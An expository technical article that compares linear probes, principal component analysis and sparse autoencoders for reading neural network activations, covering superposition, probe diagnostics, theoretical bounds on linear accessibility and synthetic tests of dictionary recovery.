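# Linear probes and principal component analysis compared with learned feature dictionaries for interpreting neural networks

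## How probes, principal components and sparse dictionaries read activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. For instance, it examines whether a language model keeps track of which language a text is in, or whether a statement is true. The encoding develops during training, which adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are good. Engineers do not specify it, so researchers have to work it out afterward.

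*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides interpretability research into two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, a researcher names a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher breaks the network into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. The standard concept-based tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label the researcher supplies from the network's activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) need no labels and belong to reverse engineering. Probes and PCA are standard statistical methods that take little compute. An SAE is itself a neural network, sometimes a very large one, and since 2025 researchers have disputed whether it adds enough beyond probes and PCA to justify training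 it.

### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one, so a sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty activations at every layer. Most of the work discussed here takes its activations from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's vector, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

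Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change every coordinate but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. Researchers instead look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

Every method starts with running the network on a chosen set of inputs and saving the activations from one layer. These are called cached activations, and researchers can analyze them later without running the network again. The choice of layer and position matters a good deal. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To choose a layer and position, they copied activations from a run on a true statement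 into a run on a false one and noted where the copy changed the model's true-or-false answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. When they used activations from the last word instead, the largest differences sometimes reflected only the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

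Looking for directions makes sense only if networks use them. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do: a network encodes concepts as directions in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. In symbols, following Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the methods,

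$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j ,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w_j$ the direction of concept $j$ and $f_j$ its strength on this input. A weak version holds that networks encode some concepts this way, a strong version that they encode all of them so. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the success of linear tools supports the weak version, while several studies have found the strong one false for some models.

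A network can encode more concepts than its activations have dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When all the concepts were constantly present, the network represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up part of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they interfere less. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen without superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, if two concepts lie at right angles to each other but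 are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both concepts even though their directions don't overlap.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions. Let their directions be

$$a=(1,\,0),\qquad b=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad c=(-0.5,\,-0.87),$$

three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, and let exactly one concept be active on each input. Any two of the arrows have an inner product of −0.5. An activation that contains only b thus reads −0.5 along a, which is interference in its simplest form. Each of the methods below can work on this plane, and they return quite different things.

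### Probes and differences of means

A probe for a yes-or-no concept usually takes the form of logistic regression. Given cached activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of 1 or 0, it solves

$$\min_{w,\beta}\; -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i=\sigma(w\cdot x_i+\beta).$$

The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. The function $\sigma$ then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the weights that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot end at a poor local solution. Fitting the probe does not change the network under study.

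An even simpler recipe needs no fitting. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones:

$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means to logistic regression because of superposition. Suppose the network encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that overlaps with it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated property. This improves classification, but the tilted weights are a worse estimate of the truth direction. The unrelated property averages out in the difference of means, provided it is equally common among true and false statements.

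When a is the concept of interest in the three-concept plane, the positive examples all sit at (1, 0), and the negatives average to (−0.5, 0) if b and c are equally common. The difference between these means is (1.5, 0), which points exactly along a. On that axis, inputs with a project to 1 and inputs with b or c project to −0.5, so a threshold halfway between, at 0.25, classifies every input correctly despite the interference. The result is the same whether a is active on a third of the inputs or a tenth.

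A probe needs labeled examples, but often not many. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements. Training a probe gives one direction for one concept, along with a score. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The score means little unless the test examples are new to the probe. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test is harder because its data differ systematically from the training data. Marks and Tegmark used OOD tests because earlier "truth" probes had failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggests that those probes had learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training sets.

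### Principal components

PCA starts from the activations alone. It computes their covariance matrix $S$, which records how the coordinates vary together around the mean activation $\mu$, and finds its eigenvectors:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top},\qquad S\,v_j=\lambda_j v_j,\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$$

The first eigenvector, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most, and $\lambda_1$ is the variance along it. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest remaining variance orthogonal to all earlier ones. PCA needs only a set of inputs, and it returns at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. The technique is about a century old, and biologists also use it on gene counts, as in *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, and on the movements of simulated molecules, as in *Principal component and clustering analysis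 on molecular dynamics data*.

With the three concepts equally common, the mean activation in the plane is zero and the covariance matrix works out at 0.5 times the identity. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA singles out no axis at all, even though the data consist of nothing but three sharp points. Now let a be active on 10% of inputs and b and c on 45% each. The variance is 0.20 along the horizontal axis and 0.675 along the vertical one. PC1 is vertical. It carries 77% of the variance, and it is the contrast between b and c, which is the direction of no concept. (The second component does lie along a, but only because b and c happen to be equally common.)

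Principal components depend on the mix of inputs, so a researcher can influence them by choosing the inputs. Marks and Tegmark built sets of statements that shared one template and one topic, so that little besides truth varied within a set. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements then separated visibly in a plot of the first two components. The principal component analysis did not use truth labels, but Marks and Tegmark had used the distinction between true and false to design the data.

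### Sparse autoencoders

Two orthogonal axes can never match three concepts, and this limit is the main reason why researchers turned to dictionary learning. The term covers methods that find a set of directions, usually more than the activation has dimensions, such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary by rebuilding activations from a few active units. The basic version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, is

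$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\alpha\|z\|_1 .$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a long list $z$. Each entry belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder with its own direction in activation space. ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its entry and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training lowers the sum of the squared reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. The penalty is the sum of the entries of $z$ times a constant $\alpha$, and it pushes most entries to zero. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so their loss is the reconstruction error alone.

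Three latents with directions a, b and c solve the example. Suppose the encoder compares each activation with the same three directions, and that all the offsets are zero. For an input with a active, the comparisons come to 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the two negative readings, which are precisely the interference, and the decoder returns a without error. The same happens for b and c, and it happens at any mix of frequencies. (An L1 penalty spoils the result slightly. With $\alpha=0.2$, the best value for the active latent is 0.9 instead of 1, because a slightly smaller entry saves more in penalty than it costs in error. This shrinkage is one reason why Gao and colleagues prefer TopK.)

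This depends on the features being sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together. If a and b are both active, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives each latent half its proper strength. If all three are active, they cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is active, so no probe, principal component or dictionary can tell the two cases apart.

In the example, the number of concepts (three) was also known in advance. In practice the researcher has to choose the number of latents, and a low loss does not show that the choice was right. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions over the whole space, but would explain nothing.

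A sparse autoencoder needs far more data than a few hundred labelled examples. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

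The latents in a learned dictionary come without names. To interpret one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and proposes a description. Templeton and colleagues identified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can search the dictionary with a sparse probe, which may use only a few latents, components or neurons. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 labelled tasks, looking for the single latent that best predicted the label in each.

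The outputs can differ just as much on a real model. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle physics network, PCA merged two properties of the detector signal into one direction, while the SAE had separate latents for them. A linear probe predicted the network's angle reconstruction errors with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for that quantity.

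### Decodable, natural, used

When one of these methods returns a direction associated with a concept, three different claims may follow, each needing different evidence. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels, but most of the disagreement between linear tools and dictionaries is about these three claims.

The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that some classifier can recover the concept from activations it was not trained on. A good probe score establishes little more than this. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that probes on the random layers of an untrained image classifier cut the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. So a concept can be decodable even if the network has not learned to represent it. A poor score is also only limited evidence that the concept is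 missing. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress that under superposition a network may encode a concept linearly even though no linear readout can recover it.

A stronger claim than decodability is that the direction is a natural unit of the representation, one of the pieces from which the network composes its activations. A direction can classify perfectly without being such a unit. In the plane with the uneven mix, the negatives for b are mostly c, so the difference in means for b lies about 20 degrees away from b, yet it is still a perfect classifier. PC1 is more clearly not a natural unit, because it appeared when the input frequencies changed while the network stayed the same. It therefore describes the inputs at least as much as the network. Dictionary methods are designed to find natural units directly, but they assume that the units are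 sparse, and a trained SAE may split one concept over several latents or merge several concepts into one latent.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes probing as correlational. Testing whether the network uses a direction requires an intervention. Researchers can delete the direction from the activations and measure what the model gets wrong, or add it and observe how the behaviour changes. Changing a network's behaviour in either way is called steering. A neuron or direction can detect a feature without contributing much to the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on the Pythia language models in which single neurons detected French text. Removing one such neuron raised the model's prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

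Successfully steering a network along a direction does not prove that the direction is a concept. PC1 is not a concept in this example, yet moving an activation of c by 1.73 along PC1 turns it into exactly b, so any later layer that distinguishes b from c will respond.

### From probes to the dispute over dictionaries

The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio, who compared their linear classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, with only a small reversal on the way. Researchers later applied the method widely to language models and found, for example, that a linear map could predict a word's part of speech from its activation. But probes cannot by themselves reveal what else the activations contain that nobody has thought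 to label.

Sparse coding goes back to vision research in the 1990s, and work on toy models in 2022 gave researchers a reason to apply it to neural networks. In 2023, two groups reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on small language models learned latents with clear meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Work on Claude 3 Sonnet followed in May 2024 and on GPT-4 in June. In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues described sparse dictionary learning as the most popular family of unsupervised methods in the field, with PCA and its relatives no longer predominant for language models. They also listed serious limits. For instance, when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

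The dispute sharpened in 2025, when two large evaluations found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs on concepts chosen in advance, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values score almost as well as fully trained ones on common tests. Others defend the approach. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the weak results to the dictionaries that SAEs learn, and think better algorithms could find better ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to known concepts, and that the value of SAEs lies in discovering unknown ones. Newer designs have not yet settled the dispute. A new variant in *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) beat older SAEs on one standard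 benchmark but improved on them only marginally on the 113 labelled datasets from one of the 2025 evaluations.

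## Mathematics and simulations with known ground truth

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model, so researchers can't check a probe or a latent against one. In a simulation, the researcher decides what the concepts are and how they combine into activations, and can then count how many a method recovers. Simulations published in 2026 showed that a linear probe can succeed on a random network that has learned nothing and can fail on a network whose encoding is perfectly linear. SAEs also did badly, even on data that fit their assumptions.

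### Why a probe can read a random network

Alain and Bengio's success with probes on an untrained image classifier is one case of a general result about random features. Let $z(x)$ be some property of the input $x$, such as the horizontal position of an object in a picture. Each unit in a random layer computes some function $\psi_\omega(x)$, where $\omega$ stands for the random weights that the unit happened to get. If $z$ is reasonably smooth, it equals a weighted average over all the units that one could possibly draw:

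$$z(x)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big].$$

A layer of width $d$ contains only $d$ of these units. A probe can give unit $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$, which replaces the full average with a sample average. The expected squared error is then at most a constant divided by $d$, where the constant depends on how complicated $z$ is as a function of the input. So a wide enough layer allows an accurate linear readout of almost any smooth property, even though only the probe was trained on that property.

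Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, conclude that researchers need a stricter test than probe accuracy. They define a "linear world model" as a network whose activations $f(x)$ satisfy

$$f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2\,\|W\|_F^2 .$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the set of factors that generated the input, transformed so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The matrix $W$ gives each factor a direction, $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, which must be uncorrelated with the factors. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the remainder relative to the variance that the factors carry. When it is small, most of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the factors.

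This is a much stronger property than decodability. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates of equal variance, two of which hold two factors and 98 of which hold unrelated information. A probe can read both factors without error, yet they account for only 2% of the variance.

The paper proposes three diagnostics. All of them use $R^2$, the share of variance in a target that a regression explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activation, and its score is the forward $R^2$. Reverse predictivity runs the regression the other way, from the factors to the activation:

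$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-W_{\mathrm{rev}}\,z(x)-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\|^2}.$$

In the example with 100 coordinates it would be 0.02.

A low value is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have gone, and PCA supplies the answer. A linear map from $r$ independent factors can reach at most $r$ directions in activation space, and no $r$ directions carry more variance than the first $r$ principal components. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along component $i$, this gives the ceiling

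$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}\;\le\; C_r=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

Dividing the reverse $R^2$ by $C_r$ makes networks with differently spread variance comparable.

Spectral concentration is computed from only the first $r$ principal components. Each is rescaled to variance 1 and the reverse regression is repeated, to get the share of a component's variance that is linear in the factors, averaged over the $r$ components. The remaining diagnostic tests an ordinary probe on out-of-distribution data.

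### Random and trained networks compared

To test the diagnostics where the answer was known, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors uniformly from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions. They fed the results into two-layer networks with 4 to 1,024 units per layer. They left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others to output the two factors through a linear readout, with or without strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

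Once the width reached about 100, the random networks had a forward $R^2$ close to 1, and probing no longer distinguished them from trained ones. Their reverse $R^2$ stayed near 0.2. At width 1,024, the forward $R^2$ was 1.000 for networks trained with or without weight decay, but the reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 with it and 0.78 without it. The first two principal components accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the network with weight decay, compared with about 25% in the random one.

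A plausible explanation for the effect of weight decay is that reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the factors onto the directions with the most variance. Without the penalty, the network solves the task equally well but leaves much unrelated variation in its activations. Networks that solve the same task can therefore differ in how linear they are in this strong sense.

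The other two diagnostics distinguished trained from random networks less reliably. In the OOD test, the probe was trained on factor values near the center of the square and tested on values farther out. Random networks did worse than trained ones at small and moderate widths but about as well at large widths. The spectral concentration of random networks also rose with width, from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, so this measure only partly distinguished wide trained networks from wide random ones.

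The same paper then tested six vision transformers (image models built on the transformer architecture) on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals whose twelve position coordinates are known exactly. Every layout exists in two visual styles, aquatic and western, so a probe can be trained on one style and tested on the other. Each table cell gives the result for the trained model first, then for a copy with random weights.

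| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of PCA ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
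| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Compared with random features, training raised the reverse $R^2$ about sevenfold or more in every model, a much larger change than in the forward score. But even the best model reached only 38% of its ceiling, far below the simulated network with weight decay. Within the DINOv3 family, positions could be decoded better from larger models but accounted for a smaller share of the variance, as would be expected if larger models represent more things. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labeled attributes, trained DINOv3 and CLIP models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and random ones reached 7% to 11%.

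High scores can also be misleading. On dSprites, a set of pictures of single simple shapes, the random copy of the base DINOv3 model had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.61 and the trained model 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such pictures, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything. Some comparisons of this kind changed sign when the researchers encoded the factors differently.

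A low score rules out only the claim that the chosen factors dominate the activations linearly. In the three-concept plane from the previous section, a is active on 10% of inputs and b and c on 45% each. Concept a has its own direction and the encoding is exactly linear, but the reverse $R^2$ for a alone is only 0.23, which is 30% of its ceiling of 0.77 and about the same as for the vision transformers. When all three concepts are in the factor set, the reverse $R^2$ is 1. A language model that encodes many thousands of concepts would have a low score for any handful of them, even if its encoding were exactly linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures give too little weight to sparse or superposed factors, and that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low.

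### When a linear encoding defeats a linear probe

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims about superposition that earlier work had often treated as one. The first is that networks represent concepts linearly, as a sum of directions. The second, called linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can recover the strengths of those concepts. Linear accessibility is the stronger requirement, and the difference can be measured by how many dimensions each requires.

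Let there be $m$ concepts, at most $k$ of them active on any input, in an activation of $d$ dimensions. With a nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation, classical results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about

$$d\approx k\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions are enough. A linear probe for concept $i$, with weights $b_i$, is worse off because of interference. If $a_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $z_j$ its strength, the probe's reading is

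$$\langle b_i,x\rangle = z_i\,\langle b_i,a_i\rangle+\sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,\langle b_i,a_j\rangle .$$

Up to $k$ unwanted terms can be present at once, and in the worst case they all have the same sign. To keep their sum below a tolerance $\epsilon$ on every input, each overlap has to stay below roughly $\epsilon/k$. Fitting $m$ directions into a space with all overlaps below $\mu$ requires on the order of $\log m/\mu^2$ dimensions. Setting $\mu=\epsilon/k$ gives $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$, which is quadratic in the number of active concepts.

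Could a cleverer choice of probes avoid the square? Garg and colleagues prove that it can save little more than a logarithm. They consider the table of all overlaps between probes and concept directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. A known theorem states that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a sizable entry somewhere else. Applied to every large group of concepts, it shows that each group contains a pair in which one concept disturbs the other's probe. A theorem about graphs then turns these many pairs into a single unlucky probe that at least $2k$ other concepts disturb. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, and an input on which exactly those $k$ are active breaks the tolerance. The resulting lower bound is

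$$d\gtrsim\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

Adding an offset and an activation function to the probe barely changes it.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the two formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Sparse recovery then needs $100\times\ln(10{,}000)\approx 920$ dimensions, while linear recovery needs $10{,}000/\ln(100)\times\ln(10{,}000)\approx 20{,}000$. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for sparse recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

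The comparison shows how differently the two requirements grow, but the figures are not very reliable, because both formulas contain unknown constants that the calculation sets to 1. The quadratic lower bound also holds only when $\epsilon>\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, which for these values of $k$ and $m$ means a tolerance above 2.2. Concept strengths lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1. Strictly, then, the theorem does not cover this example. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a million concepts, it applies only up to about 36 active concepts.

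The bound is also a demand on all the probes together, on every combination of concepts, including the most damaging one. In Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, the question is what happens on a typical input instead. If concept directions are random, each unwanted term has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$ and a random sign. In the worst case $k$ such terms add up to $k/\sqrt d$, but usually most of them cancel and the sum is nearer to $\sqrt{k/d}$. The square disappears, and about $k\log m$ dimensions suffice. In the noiseless case the exact condition is

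$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

With a million concepts, 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 15,000 dimensions for all million probes to be right at once. The random construction behind the worst-case guarantee would need over two million dimensions at the same tolerance, which is more than the number of concepts. For a single probe, the same inequality without the factor for the number of concepts gives about 4,200 dimensions, which a model with 4,096 nearly has. This may be why single-concept probes work so well in practice even though a complete linear readout looks impossible.

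Vompa checked the theory in simulations with 512 to 4,096 concepts in 64 to 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, the failure rate approached the prediction from a Gaussian approximation. The directions in a real model are not random, though. Related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" tend to have similar directions, which helps a probe when they occur together but may mislead it in a text about Christmas in July. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

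Garg and colleagues also prove that a successful probe must be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other concepts, but doesn't have to lie along the direction of its own concept. They construct a case in which every probe is almost perpendicular to the direction of the concept it reads, but the probes still recover all the concepts within the tolerance. This case requires long vectors and does not occur when the probes and concept directions all have length close to 1.

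### Unseen combinations

A probe's training data usually include some concepts that never occur together, which can make a concept easier to detect. For example, suppose the strengths in the three-concept plane vary between 0 and 1, two concepts are active at a time, and a probe is trained to detect whether the strength of a exceeds 0.5. The training data contain a with b and b with c, but never a with c. The only straight boundary that classifies every training input correctly runs parallel to b, so b has no effect on the probe's reading.

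In this plane c equals −a − b, so the probe's reading is the strength of a minus the strength of c. This doesn't affect accuracy on the training data, because a and c never occur together there. On the unseen pair, the probe correctly classifies every case below 0.5 but only a quarter of those above it, so accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of failure at other angles. In their version a is twice as long as b and c, and accuracy at the angles used here is 75%.

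The activations still contain all the information. The three arrows divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of concepts. An activation's sector shows which pair is active, and simple algebra then gives both strengths. But finding the sector is a nonlinear step, which a linear probe cannot perform.

### When a sparse code is unique

A sparse dictionary could take that step if the solution is unique. This involves two separate problems: whether the code is unique for a given dictionary, and whether the dictionary itself is unique.

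Suppose that two codes with at most $k$ active entries produce the same activation under a known dictionary $W$. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $W$ maps it to zero. The code is therefore unique if no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions cancels out. The usual condition in compressed sensing is somewhat stronger and requires $W$ to nearly preserve the length of every vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so that sparse codes that are far apart produce activations that are far apart. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once $d$ is around $k\log(m/k)$. The plane example meets the uniqueness condition when one concept is active at a time. When two can be active, a + b + c = 0 implies that "a and b at full strength" and "c at minus full strength" produce the same point, so uniqueness depends on the rule that strengths cannot be negative.

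The dictionary is harder to recover. Let the columns of $A$ be the feature directions and $z$ their strengths. For any invertible matrix $M$, the activations $Az$ can also be written as $(AM)(M^{-1}z)$, with different directions and strengths. Both versions give exactly the same reconstruction, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as the sparsity of the strengths, which is sufficient if the data are varied enough.

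*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a rather strong version of this result. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a list of $M$, that different sparse codes stay distinguishable, and that every combination of $K$ directions occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the same activations with a limit below $K$ on active directions, or with the same limit and $M$ directions in total. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

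They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The single word "sidewalktree" saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks start to appear separately, it works better to have a word for each.

No collection of texts could satisfy the assumption about combinations, because a million concepts allow about $10^{442}$ different sets of 100. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore prove a weaker result for dictionaries that are too small to represent every concept and are trained on a particular kind of data. Such a dictionary approximately recovers the most common concepts in that data if the number of active latents is suitable and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Larger dictionaries should then keep the concepts that smaller ones found and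 add more.

The prediction held up fairly well on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15%, as expected, because PCA's output depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Real concepts should be stable across data sets, which principal components are not. But stability is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because two SAEs can share a mistake.

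### Testing autoencoders against the true dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made that comparison on data with known ground truth. They used a random matrix to mix between 50 and 10,000 concepts into fewer dimensions, usually with ten concepts active per input and strengths between 0 and 1. The task was again to detect whether the first concept was stronger than 0.5. This concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the OOD test.

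Their main comparison is between two ways of finding a sparse code. An SAE encoder learns one fixed calculation during training and applies it to every activation in a single pass. The alternative is to solve a fresh problem for each activation $x$:

$$\min_h\;\tfrac12\,\|x-Wh\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|h\|_1 .$$

FISTA, a standard algorithm for this, starts with a code $h$ of all zeros and compares the reconstruction $Wh$ with $x$. It then adjusts all the entries of $h$ at once to reduce the error, shrinks them slightly toward zero, and repeats, typically a hundred times or more. If interference makes an entry too large, later rounds can shrink it. FISTA needs a dictionary, but it learns nothing from the training data itself, so it cannot learn which concepts tend to occur together.

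When the researchers gave FISTA the true dictionary, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size, and its accuracy on the unseen combinations was about 97%. So neither superposition nor the new combinations made the problem unsolvable.

Without the true dictionary, results were much worse. The study scores recovery by matching each true concept with one latent and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary, improved from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. Autoencoders with ReLU or TopK encoders leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 samples. JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a different threshold rule, got worse with more data and fell below 0.1. On the unseen combinations, classical dictionary learning reached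 88% accuracy, a linear probe on the raw activations reached 68%, and all the autoencoders did worse than the probe. Korznikov and colleagues also found poor recovery in their own synthetic test.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA to find out which part of the autoencoder was causing the errors. For most types of autoencoder, this hardly improved recovery, which stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. Classical dictionary learning scored 0.75 to 0.95 in the range where it worked. The learned dictionary vectors had the right lengths but the wrong directions. With 5,000 concepts, a ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents for ten true concepts, and fewer than 1% of those latents were correct. A TopK autoencoder activated the right number, but only 3% were correct.

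A larger encoder did not solve the problem either. In a small example with three concepts, an extra layer made recovery nearly perfect on combinations seen in training, but the autoencoder still assigned every point from the unseen pair to one of the training pairs.

The paper concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck. This seems right for most of the runs, but for the TopK autoencoder at 100 concepts, the encoder seems to have been the weaker part. The autoencoder's directions were good, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA with its dictionary scored about 0.87 on the unseen combinations. The autoencoder's own latents did much worse, and only about half of those it switched on were correct. When classical dictionary learning started from a TopK dictionary, it took about five rounds of updates to reach a level that took around 50 from a random start.

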